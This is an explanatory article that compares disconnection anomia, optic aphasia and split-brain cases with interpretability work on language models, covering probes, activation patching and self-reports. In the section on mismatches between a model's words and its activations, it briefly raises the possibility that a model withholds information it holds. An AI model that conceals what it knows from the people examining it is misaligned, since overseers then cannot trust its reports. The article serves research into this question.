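# Disconnection anomia and language models: information a system holds but cannot report

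## What is disconnection anomia, and what is a language model's self-report?

Anomia is the failure to name something, whatever the cause. In disconnection anomia, the brain regions that perceive an object and those that produce speech still work, but signals no longer pass between them. Neurologists have described such cases since the late nineteenth century. Researchers now see something similar in large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. They can find information in a model's internal numbers that the model's answers leave out or contradict.

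In *A Human Cerebral Deconnection Syndrome* (1962), the neurologist Norman Geschwind and his collaborator Edith Kaplan reported on a 42-year-old man who had had surgery for a brain tumour. When he held an object in his left hand, hidden from view, he gave it the wrong name, but he could show how to use it even while he was describing it wrongly. Geschwind and Kaplan attributed this to damage to the corpus callosum, the large fibre bundle that joins the two halves of the brain.

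### Four reasons for failing to name an object

Naming an object one sees takes several steps. *Naming and Knowing Revisited*, an eye-tracking study of people who are gradually losing language, lists them as recognising the object, accessing its meaning, retrieving the word and saying it. Trouble at any step can stop a person from naming the object. A clinician therefore learns little from a wrong word alone, and the diagnosis depends on what else the person can do.

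The person may not perceive the object properly. Poor eyesight causes this, and so does apperceptive visual agnosia, in which the eyes work but the brain does not form a usable shape from their signals. People with this condition have trouble copying a drawing.

In associative visual agnosia, a person perceives an object's shape but does not recognise what the object is. *Assessing higher-order visual functions* (Oliveira, Sousa and colleagues, 2025) describes patients who can sketch an object accurately and say what it looks like, yet cannot name it or say what it is for. They may recognise it at once by touch or sound.

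A third possibility is that the person knows what the thing is for but cannot find its name, whether they see it, feel it or hear it defined. After a stroke, such failures are often erratic, and a person may say "doll" for "dog" on one attempt and get it right on another. Some researchers use the word anomia only for this kind of failure. *A Principled Relation between Reading and Naming in Acquired and Developmental Anomia* excludes damage to the concept itself from anomia, because such damage also impairs understanding words and using objects. The broader usage is practical because it lets one say a person has anomia before knowing why.

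In disconnection anomia, perception is cut off from language. The person perceives the object and responds to it correctly but can't name it. They still know the name, since they can say it readily when the object is presented in another way, so the failure is limited to one combination of input and output.

For objects shown to the eye, the four causes should give these patterns:

| Cause of the failure | Copies or matches the shape | Shows the use, or sorts by kind, from sight | Names by touch or from a definition |
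|---|---|---|---|
| Not perceived | No | No | Yes |
| Not recognised | Yes | No | Yes |
| Name lost for every sense | Yes | Yes | No |
| Perception cut off from language | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Rodrigues, Adda and colleagues (2008), in *Cognitive deficits associated with optic aphasia*, considered these alternatives in a 52-year-old truck driver who had had a stroke. He named 25 of 60 items by sight and 15 of 15 by touch, so he had not lost the names. He copied pictures and did well on most tests of visual form, which suggested that his perception was not at fault, and he still knew things about the objects he could not name. They diagnosed optic aphasia, in which only naming by sight is impaired. The comparison between sight and touch is rough, because the 60-item picture test and the 15 objects he handled may not be equally hard to name.

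Real patients fit the table less neatly than this one did, and specialists disagree about some of its cells. Rodrigues and colleagues list recognition through the other senses as impaired in associative agnosia, while Oliveira and colleagues describe it as spared. Geschwind raised a deeper objection in *Disconnexion Syndromes in Animals and Man*, the long 1965 paper that set out his general theory. He argued that recognition consists only of responses such as naming an object, drawing it, handling it and picking it out from a group, rather than being a single step. On this view, "did the patient recognise it?" has no answer until the response is specified. He concluded that most of the classical agnosias were naming failures caused by disconnection. Clinicians have kept associative agnosia as a category. But Geschwind's advice to describe a case by listing which responses to which stimuli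 survive does not depend on his being right about recognition, and it applies to machines as well as patients.

### Why the left hand depends on a crossing

Cutting a pathway can leave such a selective gap because speech depends mostly on one hemisphere, while touch and sight are divided between the two. Much of the evidence about speech comes from the Wada test, in which a doctor briefly anaesthetises one hemisphere through the artery that supplies it and checks whether the patient can still talk. *Leftward asymmetry of the planum temporale and its association with language* (Karlsson and Ocklenburg, 2025) cites results from 262 people with epilepsy. Of the 140 right-handers, 96% depended on the left hemisphere for speech and 4% on the right. Of the other 122, 70% depended on the left, 15% on the right and 15% on both. Across methods, including brain imaging in healthy people, speech is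 left-sided in about 81–96% of right-handers and 67–84% of left-handers.

Researchers still don't know why the left side has this role. Karlsson and Ocklenburg find no convincing evidence that the size of the planum temporale predicts which side handles a person's language. This patch of cortex overlaps an area central to understanding speech and is usually larger on the left, so for decades its size seemed the obvious explanation. Its fine structure, such as the density of nerve fibres within it, is a somewhat better predictor.

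Touch from each hand goes largely to the opposite hemisphere, which also controls that hand's fingers. Both hemispheres contribute to control of the upper arm, according to *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020). Vision also crosses, but it is divided by side of the scene rather than by eye. In each eye, fibres from the half of the retina nearer the nose cross to the other side of the brain, while fibres from the half nearer the temple stay on their own side. Everything to the left of the point a person is looking at therefore arrives in the right hemisphere. The border is sharp enough that a difference between the two sides shows up even for targets a quarter of a degree from the point of gaze, according to *The optic chiasm*, a review of this wiring.

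Most people can say the name of an object they feel with their left hand only after information about it has crossed to the left hemisphere, mainly through the corpus callosum. Without that connection, the right hemisphere can still guide the left hand.

### The parts of a language model

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its answer one token at a time. For each token position it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers called the residual stream. The model consists of a stack of layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study that draws many of its examples from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, describes the residual stream as a memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At the bottom of the stack, the vector encodes little more than which token is at that position. Each layer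 adds the result of its computation to the vector. At the top, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix to get one score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine what it writes next.

A model's activations are the numbers it computes while producing the next word, and an internal representation is a pattern in them that carries information about something. This information can be about a word's part of speech, the length of a line, or whether the text reads like a test, and much of it never shows up in the next word. The same study identifies a small part of the activations, the J-space, that on average makes the model more likely to say particular words.

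A multimodal model also accepts pictures. Its vision encoder, a separate network, turns an image into a series of vectors, and a connector converts these to the size and format that the language model uses for its tokens. *LatentLens* (2026) describes a common recipe in which developers freeze both the encoder and the language model and train only the connector, on pictures with captions. In Google's Gemma 3, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the encoder divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, then averages neighbouring patches to produce 256 vectors, each covering a square of 56 by 56 pixels. These "visual tokens" enter the prompt alongside the text. The language model may not be able to put everything they carry into words, and it never receives the detail that the averaging removed.

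### Reading activations and changing them

Researchers can find out what information a patient's right hemisphere holds only through some response from the patient. If they have a model's weights, they can inspect every activation directly. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict one property from the activations. For example, a probe might use the vector at the tenth layer to predict whether the sentence so far is true. If it predicts well on new examples, the activations contain that information. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that such a result is generally only a correlation, and the model may not use the information that the probe has learned to use.

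To test whether a pattern in a model's activations affects the output, researchers may delete the pattern, strengthen it, or copy activations from one run into another (activation patching). If the output changes accordingly, the pattern does affect it.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used both probes and activation transplants on a small image model (ViT-B/32) trained to count black shapes. They took a picture with two shapes and a copy with one of them removed. When they transplanted the middle-layer activations of the shape common to both pictures from the two-shape run into the one-shape run, the model's answer changed from 1 to 2. Yet probes could read the total only poorly from shape positions in those layers. In the final layers, probes read the total from shape positions with over 90% accuracy, but transplanting those activations did not change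 the answer. A probe can therefore read information well from activations that don't affect the answer and poorly from activations that do. The pattern held over 20 pairs of pictures, though the study used only one small network trained for one task.

The gap exists in language models too. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether four models encode the broader category a concept belongs to, and whether editing that information changes the words they predict. Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B scored relatively high on both tests. In Alibaba's Qwen3 14B, probes often detected the category with reasonable accuracy, but editing the information had only a weak effect. Inspecting a probe more closely doesn't settle whether the model uses the information it detects. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) analysed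 a probe for true and false statements and found that the features most closely aligned with it need not be the ones that drive the model's behaviour.

An intervention on one representation may not change a model's behavior, even if the model uses that representation, because the model may represent the same thing in several places. Barez and colleagues give refusal as an example. Researchers have found a direction in the activations that makes a model refuse or comply, but this does not show that refusal is represented nowhere else. So while a successful edit is good evidence that the model uses a representation, a failed edit is much weaker evidence that it doesn't.

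### Present, used and reported

We can therefore test separately whether a piece of information in a model is present, used, and reported. It is present if someone can decode it from the activations. It is used if changing it changes some behaviour other than the report, such as a choice between options or the next step of a calculation. It is reported if the model states it correctly when asked. The counting experiment could not separate use from report because the count was the network's only output. Geschwind's patient did show the two separately. He could draw the hidden object afterwards and demonstrate what it was for, but he could not say what it was.

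An object report describes the thing presented, as when a model is shown a picture and answers "a hammer". A state report describes the model's own processing, as in "I was thinking of a hammer". Anyone can check an object report against the picture, but checking a state report requires independent evidence about the activations. That evidence comes from probes and interventions, which have the difficulties just described. Within research on self-reports, *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) further distinguishes reports of an internal state from reports of behaviour that an outside observer could also see.

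A model's report about its own state can be correct even if the state played no part in producing it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer because it learned the phrase in training. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) counts a self-report as introspection only if the state it describes helped to cause it. Even a report that meets this condition may measure the state poorly. *Don't Ask* (2026) found that models' numerical ratings of their emotional states change when researchers alter the corresponding activations, but that asking for a rating also disturbs the state.

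When a model's words and its activations disagree, there are four possible explanations. The information may be missing, for example because the vision encoder averaged it away and the probe picked up a correlate instead. It may be present but unused, like the count in the final layers of Huang and Chang's network. It may affect other behaviour but be unavailable for report, whatever question is asked, which would resemble disconnection anomia. Or the model may be withholding it, in which case a different prompt or incentive should bring it out. The last two are hard to separate, because a researcher who has failed to find the right question cannot be sure that none exists. Geschwind dismissed malingering in his patient in a single sentence, but researchers cannot dismiss withholding in a language model so quickly, because developers train these systems to decline some questions they could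 answer.

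## What can people with a cut corpus callosum do with an object they cannot name?

Geschwind and Kaplan's patient misnamed objects he held out of sight in his left hand, calling a screwdriver a rubber band and a coin a cigarette lighter. He could still show how to use such an object, draw it with his left hand, and afterwards pick it out of a group with that hand, by touch or by pointing.

The patient could not use either hand to select or draw an object that the other hand had held. He could do both tasks when the same hand had held the object, so he could feel shapes well enough with either hand. Geschwind concluded that information from touch could not cross between the hemispheres in either direction.

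The patient also often carried out spoken commands wrongly with his left hand, and he made mistakes when he wrote with it, whether or not he was taking dictation. He wrote normally with his right hand, apart from interference from a grasp reflex.

Geschwind and Kaplan's patient was not an ideal case. Besides his brain tumour, he had weakness on his right side and definite signs of intellectual decline, and they called damage to the corpus callosum only the probable cause of his symptoms. General decline could make someone bad at naming, but it would not explain why one of his hands could draw an object that the other could not.

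### Wrong names and rejected names

When the patient misnamed an object, Geschwind and Kaplan offered him several names to choose from, and he usually did not choose the right one. Neurologists of the time expected a person with a naming problem to accept the correct word on hearing it, and took failure to do so as a sign of agnosia.

Geschwind explained the rejection differently. To accept a name, a person has to compare what the word brings to mind with what the hand is feeling. In this man, the word reached the left hemisphere and the feeling reached the right, so neither hemisphere could compare the two. A patient who cannot produce a name but can pick it from a list must have some connection left.

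He applied the same reasoning to the errors. If no information about the object reaches the speech area, the wrong name need not resemble the right one, and a patient may call a screwdriver a rubber band. If some information gets through, the errors should be closer to the right name. We can therefore judge how complete a disconnection is by whether the patient accepts the right name when offered it and by how closely the wrong names relate to the object.

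Neither sign is enough for a diagnosis. Geschwind observed that people with ordinary anomia often reject the correct word too, and that their errors may be unrelated to it in meaning or sound. He derived the link between errors and completeness from anatomy, and he called his account of how partial information might shape a patient's answers highly speculative.

People kept asking Geschwind and Kaplan why a man who could speak normally and knew what was in his left hand couldn't say so. Geschwind thought the word "patient" caused the confusion. The part of the brain that produced speech was not the part that had information about the object. He therefore wanted to ask under what conditions each hemisphere recognised an object, instead of whether the man did.

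### The patients who seemed normal

Evidence against this account came from A. J. Akelaitis and his co-workers, who in the 1940s examined people after surgeons had cut their corpus callosum to treat epilepsy, and mostly found no such deficits. Geschwind accepted that the examinations were good. But most of the patients had had brain damage since early childhood, and he suggested that both of their hemispheres might have taken on language. He also suspected that repeated seizures open up little-used routes between the hemispheres.

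He supported this with a small comparison. Six of Akelaitis's patients had lost the splenium, the rear part of the corpus callosum. All six had severe epilepsy, and five had damage dating from early childhood. They could all still read words in the left half of the visual field. Three patients of other doctors had never had seizures and had the splenium cut during treatment for cysts. All three lost the ability to read words there.

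The two groups differed in both seizures and early damage, so the comparison cannot show which mattered. Epilepsy can't be the whole explanation, because the patients who later made the disconnection syndrome famous also had it. Another possibility is that some early operations left fibres intact. Funnell, Corballis and Gazzaniga (2000), in *Cortical and Subcortical Interhemispheric Interactions Following Partial and Complete Callosotomy*, point out that before magnetic resonance imaging nobody could confirm how much a surgeon had cut. They suspect that spared fibres account for many of the contradictions in this literature.

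### Showing something to one hemisphere

From the early 1960s, Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga studied people who had undergone callosotomy, surgery that cuts the corpus callosum. In some of them, surgeons had also cut smaller connections between the hemispheres. These "split-brain" patients seemed ordinary in daily life and said they felt unchanged, according to de Haan and colleagues. Their deficits appeared only when an experimenter restricted a stimulus to one hemisphere.

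To test touch, the experimenter puts an object in one of the patient's hands, out of sight. To test vision, the experimenter has the patient stare at a central point and shows a picture to one side for about 150 milliseconds, too briefly for the patient to look over at it. Researchers later showed pictures for longer by tracking the patient's eyes and shifting the image with each eye movement, so that it stayed on the same side of the point of gaze.

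Patients easily named a picture that appeared on the right, or pointed to it with the right hand. When a picture appeared on the left, they typically said they had seen nothing, but their left hand could pick out the matching object. The patient J.W. drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared on his left, and showed no insight into why he had drawn it.

In *The disconnection syndrome*, Seymour, Reuter-Lorenz and Gazzaniga (1994) measured how little information crossed between J.W.'s hemispheres 13 years after his surgery. They showed him two digits and asked whether they were the same. When both appeared on the same side, and so reached the same hemisphere, he was right 87–99% of the time, depending on the side and the hand he used to answer. With one digit on each side, he scored 48% with his right hand and 54% with his left over 576 trials each, which is no better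 than guessing.

More recent patients show similar effects. Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, put an object into the left hand of a blindfolded woman known as TJ, whose corpus callosum had been completely cut. She said that she felt nothing. Yet when an experimenter touched a spot on her fingers, she correctly indicated it with the thumb of the same hand on all 26 trials across her two hands. When she had to show the matching spot on the other hand, she was correct on only 4 of 30 trials. She clearly had feeling in her left hand, despite her report. The touch test did not establish whether she also recognised the object, which would have required a test like Geschwind and Kaplan's selection test.

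### Cross-cueing

A patient with no working corpus callosum may still name something that only the right hemisphere has received. One way to do this is cross-cueing, in which one hemisphere produces a movement or sound that the other can detect. Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018), in *Unifying control over the body*, suggest that the cue may be an eye or face movement too small for an observer to notice.

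In one experiment, a patient called L.B. saw numbers from 2 to 9, one at a time, on his left. He named them accurately but took steadily longer as the numbers got larger. He explained that he counted silently until one of the numbers "stood out". The right hemisphere presumably contributed some signal when the count reached the right number, but the experimenters could not tell whether this was a faint muscle movement or a message through deeper parts of the brain. L.B. may also be a poor guide to other patients, because Seymour and colleagues note that two of his three brain scans showed a small patch of tissue where the splenium should have been cut.

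In a more open version, a digit appeared on J.W.'s left, and he guessed aloud while his left hand pointed up or down to mean "higher" or "lower", until he reached the right answer. de Haan and colleagues point out that J.W. may have known the digit all along and needed help saying it, so his success need not show two minds talking to each other.

Cueing is easiest when there are few possible answers. A twitch can distinguish "one" from "two", but it is much harder to convey that an object is a screwdriver to someone with no list of candidates. Experimenters can guard against cueing by using many possible objects and measuring response times. L.B. and another patient, C.C., took 200–300 milliseconds longer to name one of two possible numbers when it appeared on the left than when it appeared on the right.

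Patients can also seem to combine information from both sides when they have not. When J.W. had to say which of two digits was larger, he could score 78% using only one of them, by guessing that it was the larger if it was high and the smaller if it was low. Seymour and colleagues found that he scored 73% with his right hand and 78% with his left when this strategy could work, but scored at chance when it could not.

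In another experiment J.W. saw a word on each side, such as "tooth" and "brush", and often drew a picture that combined them. Funnell and colleagues report that he did this much more often when he could see the paper. Apparently both hemispheres could guide the same hand, and each contributed to the drawing. When the words were "break" and "fast", neither of which suggests the combined meaning, he never drew a breakfast.

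### Does the surgery divide the person?

*Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness* (Pinto, Neville and colleagues, 2017) challenged the textbook account with tests of two patients whose scans confirmed a complete cut. Like J.W., these patients could not compare a stimulus on the left with one on the right. But they could report that a stimulus had appeared, wherever it was in the visual field, and they reported its location, orientation and identity well above chance. They did equally well answering with the left hand, the right hand or aloud, even on trials where they felt confident. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the surgery splits perception but leaves one conscious person.

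Volz and colleagues replied that cross-cueing, crude location information travelling through deeper brain structures, or each hemisphere's control of the hand on its own side could produce this pattern without any unified consciousness. They also described the findings differently, saying that a patient answering with the hemisphere that had not received the picture could report where it was, which a simple cue can convey, but not what it was.

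Pinto and colleagues objected that cueing takes time, yet their patients were no slower to indicate location by hand when the information had to cross between hemispheres. Volz and colleagues answered that people who have lived without a corpus callosum for many years may have become very fast at cueing. That is plausible, but it makes cross-cueing harder to rule out, because equal speed is no longer evidence against it. Same-side control would explain the equal speed more directly. But it cannot explain the correct spoken answers, and Pinto and colleagues did not report response times for those experiments.

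Volz and colleagues also had evidence for two separate streams of consciousness. Split-brain patients could remember two sequences of visual patterns, one on each side, but people with intact brains could not. The patients also found a target about twice as fast when researchers divided the display between the two sides, while the comparison group showed no such advantage. These results are good evidence that two hemispheres can process information independently, but they do not establish that each is conscious, since an ordinary brain also does many things in parallel without awareness.

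A later experiment weakens the case for treating confidence as a sign of awareness. *Visual integration across fixation* (2023) tested DDC, one of the two patients in Pinto's study, and found that he was very poor at matching stimuli across the midline but very confident in his performance. He could combine information from the two sides when the task forced him to work deliberately, one step at a time. The study proposes that he had lost a fast, automatic route through the splenium but could still use a slow, conscious one.

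De Haan and colleagues, who disagree about whether a split-brain patient has one consciousness or two, agreed in their review that the evidence could not settle the question. They also agreed that the patients tested can detect and locate things across the whole visual field. When earlier patients said they saw "nothing" on the left, they may have meant that they could not identify or name what they saw.

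One patient who gave Pinto and colleagues evidence of unity still had trouble with names. He was much better at matching pictures to words when the pictures appeared on the right, and at matching pictures to other pictures when they appeared on the left. This was true whether he answered aloud or with either hand. For him, the type of judgment mattered more than how he answered, which does not fit the simple account that the right hemisphere has the answer and lacks only the ability to speak.

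### How much of the corpus callosum is enough?

According to Funnell and colleagues, information from touch crosses the corpus callosum towards the back of its middle section, sound crosses behind that, and vision crosses in the splenium. When surgeons spared only a third of the splenium, patients could still transfer visual information between the hemispheres but not information from the other senses.

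A partial cut can also let through only some kinds of information from a single sense. Funnell and colleagues tested a woman whose scans showed a few surviving fibres at both ends of the corpus callosum. When "break" and "fast" appeared on opposite sides, she drew a breakfast, and she combined the words in all the other pairs too. But she could not tell whether two objects on opposite sides matched in colour, size, shape or number. She judged rhymes correctly 77% of the time when the words also looked alike, as "look" and "book" do, but was at chance when they looked different, as "rule" and "tool" do. The surviving fibres apparently carried meaning better than appearance. This supports Geschwind's idea that disconnection comes in degrees, though Funnell and colleagues did not measure whether her naming errors were closer to the target.

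Bekir and colleagues compared three people who had had a complete callosotomy with BT, a man who kept only about a centimetre of the splenium. They expected BT to transfer visual information between his hemispheres but not tactile information, yet he transferred both.

| Patient | Corpus callosum | Months since surgery | Objects named, right hand | Objects named, left hand | Touch located on the same hand | Touch located across hands |
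|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NR | Fully cut | 6 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| TJ | Fully cut | 34 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 1 | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 |
| LJ | Fully cut | 26 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 |
| BT | Part of splenium kept | 70–87 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The touch results separate BT from the others more convincingly than the naming results do. Bekir and colleagues count NR as unable to name objects in his left hand because getting 3 of 5 right is not significantly above a chance rate of 20%. But that rate assumes he was choosing among five known objects. Someone who could have said any word would be unlikely to get three right by luck. NR may have had some information about the objects or been able to narrow down the possibilities.

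BT also had at least twice as long to recover as anyone else in the study. Earlier patients who kept only the splenium did show deficits, but researchers had tested some of them within six months of surgery. Bekir and colleagues think BT's brain may have reorganised itself around the remaining fibres, perhaps because he had just enough of them. They had no earlier tests of him to check this. Time alone does not seem to be enough, since J.W. was still at chance 13 years after a complete cut.

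Bekir and colleagues sided with Volz against Pinto because none of the three complete cases showed the unity that Pinto had reported. Timing also limits this comparison, because Pinto's patients had lived with a cut corpus callosum for many years, whereas these three had had at most 34 months to find other ways of passing information between the hemispheres.

It is also unclear what information passes through BT's splenium. Its fibres reach the temporal lobes as well as the visual areas, and Bekir and colleagues suggest that they may carry concepts instead of raw sensation. A concept might be enough for BT to name a spoon, but it is harder to see how it would let him identify which finger an experimenter had touched, which he did correctly every time.

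## How can naming fail for one sense only?

The German physician Carl Samuel Freund introduced the term optic aphasia, for people who recognise objects by sight but cannot name them, in a paper that began to appear in 1889. According to the English translation, Freund (1991), he based the paper on a talk in Breslau, a short version of which had appeared the year before as "Some borderline cases between aphasia and agnosia". Neurologists still disagree about whether these patients have an aphasia or an agnosia.

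Freund's explanation involves two injuries, and a single stroke can cause both. Damage to the visual areas at the back of the left hemisphere leaves a person blind to everything on the right (right hemianopia), so only the right hemisphere receives visual information. Damage to the splenium then stops that information from crossing to the language areas on the left. Split-brain patients can still name what appears on their right, but a person with both injuries cannot, and so has trouble naming anything by sight. Touch and hearing reach the language areas by other routes.

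Lhermitte and Beauvois described a typical patient, Jules F., in 1973. He misnamed 35 of 130 objects and pictures by sight, but only 11 of 120 objects by touch, 1 of 25 from their sounds and 5 of 125 from definitions. He called a boot a hat while miming pulling on a boot. Having seen a house earlier, he called a tree a house with a straw roof. When asked to draw what he had seen, he drew a tree and insisted it was a straw roof. He could also draw a good house on request, so he had not mistaken the tree for one.

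### Touch, hearing and colour

Naming can fail in a similar way for touch. In 1978 Beauvois and colleagues described a patient who had this trouble with both hands, whereas Geschwind and Kaplan's patient had misnamed objects only in his left hand. A cut between the hemispheres would not explain trouble with the right hand, which suggests some further damage, such as a break within the left hemisphere. Naming can also fail for both vision and touch in the same person. In 1996 Endo and colleagues reported a patient who had optic aphasia and the two-handed tactile disorder.

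*Auditory modality-specific anomia* (Denes and Semenza, 1975) describes a patient who, after a stroke, could hear speech but no longer understand it. He could match a sound to the thing that makes it, but he could name almost no sounds. Such cases are rare. Earlier research had shown that most people with aphasia have the same trouble finding a name whichever sense they use.

Naming can also fail for only one kind of information within a sense. Geschwind and Fusillo studied a man who could not read and consistently misnamed colours, but misnamed an object only once in many sessions. He matched and sorted colours correctly, passed the standard Ishihara test for colour blindness and paired colours with pictures of the right objects. Yet he generally rejected the correct colour name when he heard it. When told that something was red, he replied that it looked grey to him, or perhaps reddish-grey.

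The patient made one sorting error, which Geschwind thought was the most instructive result. The examiners gave him a pile of chips in two shades of each primary colour, showed him a red chip and asked him to pick up all the red ones. He examined the chips slowly, one at a time, and picked out all those of the right shade, along with all those of one shade of green, which he called "a different shade of red". But he could then separate the red chips from the green ones, and when he saw a chip of the other green, he said without hesitation that it belonged with the green pile.

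Geschwind blamed the examiners' instruction, which asked for "red" chips instead of chips that matched the one they were holding up, so the man probably named each chip to himself. Once he had misnamed a green chip as red, he collected the rest of that shade. Nobody could observe this silent naming, but he separated the piles so easily afterwards that he must have seen the difference between the colours.

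A task that requires no speech may therefore still depend on words. This was more obvious in two people with optic aphasia, who insisted on naming each object before miming its use. They then mimed the use of whatever they had named, even when the name was wrong.

### Patient AA

AA, an 81-year-old housewife, had a stroke that damaged the back of her left hemisphere and part of the splenium. She was blind on the right and could no longer read, although she could write. Her speech was only slightly impaired. Her examiners tried to test each step between seeing an object and naming it.

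| Task | AA's score |
|---|---|
| Name real objects by sight | 12 of 25 |
| Name the same objects by touch, with the left hand | 22 of 25 |
| Name things from spoken definitions | 36 of 38 |
| Match a spoken noun to a picture | 38 of 40 |
| Sort pictures into animals, vegetables and tools | 32 of 32 |
| Mime the use of objects shown to her | 7 of 15 |
| Pick the related picture (Pyramids and Palm Trees Test) | 35 of 52 |
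| Pick the related picture (Semantic Association Test) | 41 of 76 |

Her early vision seemed adequate. She judged length, size and orientation normally, and she could tell drawings of real animals from invented ones, such as half a camel joined to half a giraffe. She was slightly impaired at copying geometric drawings, with errors on the right side, where she was blind.

Ten of her 13 errors in naming objects by sight were perseverations, meaning she repeated an earlier answer. After correctly naming a pencil sharpener, she called tweezers a pencil sharpener and said that a hammer was "used to sharpen the pencils". She called a token for old public telephones a "pencil sharpener of the past". Her examiners suggested that "of the past" came from the token, since nobody used such tokens any more. If so, she knew something about the object even though she misnamed it, but one phrase is weak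 evidence.

Her perfect sorting is better evidence that she understood what she saw. Her poor scores on the last two tests in the table suggest that she did not. In both, she saw one picture and had to choose which of two others went with it. In one item, the picture is a pyramid and the choices are a palm tree and another kind of tree. People with optic aphasia should be able to make these matches, and people with associative visual agnosia should not.

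One of the examiners' two reasons for discounting these scores was that AA tended to overlook things on the right. In 25 of her 35 errors on the Semantic Association Test, she chose the left picture when the right one was correct. The same figures imply that she chose the left picture on 28 of the 38 trials where it was correct and on 25 of the 38 where it was wrong, so her choices depended very little on which picture was related. She could have chosen this way because she overlooked the right-hand picture or because she didn't understand the relation.

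The other reason was that people may solve these puzzles partly in words, for example by thinking "Egypt" on seeing a pyramid. Someone who cannot get from a picture to a word would lose that help.

AA's miming is also hard to interpret. She mimed perfectly when she heard an object's name, so she still knew the movements. But she used her right hand, which the left hemisphere controls, and a disconnection could have kept visual information from reaching that hemisphere. She also had trouble imitating meaningless gestures. Testing her left hand would have made the result clearer.

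With colours, AA resembled Geschwind's patient. She scored 17 out of 30 when naming colour patches but pointed correctly to all five colours that the examiners named. She could also say the usual colours of 40 things shown in black-and-white drawings. Unless the examiners told her what the drawings showed, she had to get from a drawing to a spoken word, which is evidence against the idea that nothing she saw could reach her language areas.

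AA's examiners diagnosed optic aphasia. They compared her brain damage with scans of 100 healthy people to estimate which pathways she had lost, and found that the damage affected the splenium and several tracts within the left hemisphere. They speculated that some information about meaning still crossed through the anterior commissure, a smaller bridge between the temporal lobes, but not enough to select a name. Hearing the right word, or the names of the categories, would supply the rest of what she needed, which would explain why she did well at sorting and matching.

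### Where is the break?

These cases are hard to fit into the usual outline of naming, in which seeing an object leads to its meaning and the meaning leads to its name. If a person can sort pictures by kind and name things from definitions, then the connections from vision to meaning and from meaning to names both seem to work. The outline has no other connection whose damage could explain why the person can't name what they see.

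One solution is to add to the outline. Beauvois proposed in 1982 that people have separate visual and verbal stores of meaning, and that these are disconnected in optic aphasia. Ratcliff and Newcombe proposed an extra route directly from vision to names. In their account, this route and the one through meaning normally both contribute, and naming becomes unreliable when the direct route fails. No independent evidence supports such a route.

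Many patients who have trouble naming objects they see also do worse than normal on nonverbal tests or on naming through other senses. If the only fault were a disconnection between vision and language, those other abilities would be normal. McGuire and Plaut (1997), in *Systematicity and Specialization in Semantics*, cite a patient called JB who named 46% of objects by sight and 75% by touch, and correctly mimed the use of 75% of those he saw. JB was clearly worse at naming by sight, but his other two scores were also low.

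Coslett and Saffran (1989), in *Preserved object recognition and reading comprehension in optic aphasia*, gave the right hemisphere a larger role. Their patient could access the meanings of objects he could not name, and he understood written words he could not read aloud. They suggested that he relied on a store of meaning in the right hemisphere, which could not pass its contents to the speech areas. In 1992 they described a second patient who never read a word aloud but scored far above chance when he had to tell words from non-words or show that he understood a word.

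Evidence about the right hemisphere from outside the study of optic aphasia supports this explanation. The right hemisphere seems to distinguish meanings less finely than the left, so a patient who relies on it should manage broad categories and struggle with subtle ones. It also has some ability to understand concrete nouns but little access to how words sound. The patients' remaining reading ability closely matched this profile. They could match spoken nouns to print, but not grammatical or invented words, and they were insensitive to word endings.

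The explanation also suggests that more damage can cause less disability. Schnider and colleagues argued in 1994 that a complete cut through the splenium causes optic aphasia, while a partial cut causes the more disabling associative agnosia. They reasoned that after a partial cut the damaged left hemisphere still receives some visual information and continues to dominate recognition, whereas after a complete cut the right hemisphere takes over and recognizes things better. But similar-looking strokes have caused both disorders, and some patients have moved from one to the other. De Renzi suggested that people may differ in how much their right hemispheres could understand before the stroke, which is plausible but nearly impossible to check afterwards.

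### Two small faults that multiply

Optic aphasia might instead come from two injuries, each too mild to cause much trouble alone. In *A Superadditive-Impairment Theory of Optic Aphasia*, Mozer, Sitton and Farah tested this idea with a small artificial neural network. It had one pathway from vision to meaning, one from sound to meaning, one from meaning to naming, and one from meaning to gesturing.

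Each pathway worked in two stages. The first produced a fast, imperfect estimate, and the second, called "clean-up", gradually pulled that estimate towards the nearest pattern the network had stored. The pathway from meaning to names started from the rough version of the meaning, before the clean-up finished, and updated its output as the meaning became clearer.

Mozer and colleagues trained the network on 200 made-up objects. They then deleted 30% of the connections in the first stage of two pathways, one from vision to meaning and one from meaning to names. They did this 30 times, with different random deletions, to simulate 30 patients.

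| Task | Damaged pathways used | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Gesture in response to a sound | None | 0.0% |
| Name from a sound | Meaning to names | 0.5% |
| Gesture in response to a picture | Vision to meaning | 8.7% |
| Name from a picture | Both | 36.8% |

The error rates for the two tasks with one damaged pathway add up to 9.2%, about a quarter of the rate for naming pictures. A single damaged pathway's clean-up stage can usually repair the result. But when both pathways are damaged, the first takes longer to settle and feeds poor information into the second, which cannot handle it. Most of this interaction would have disappeared if the first pathway had finished before the second began. Mozer and colleagues argued that the brain does not work in separate steps like this, because passing on partial results is faster.

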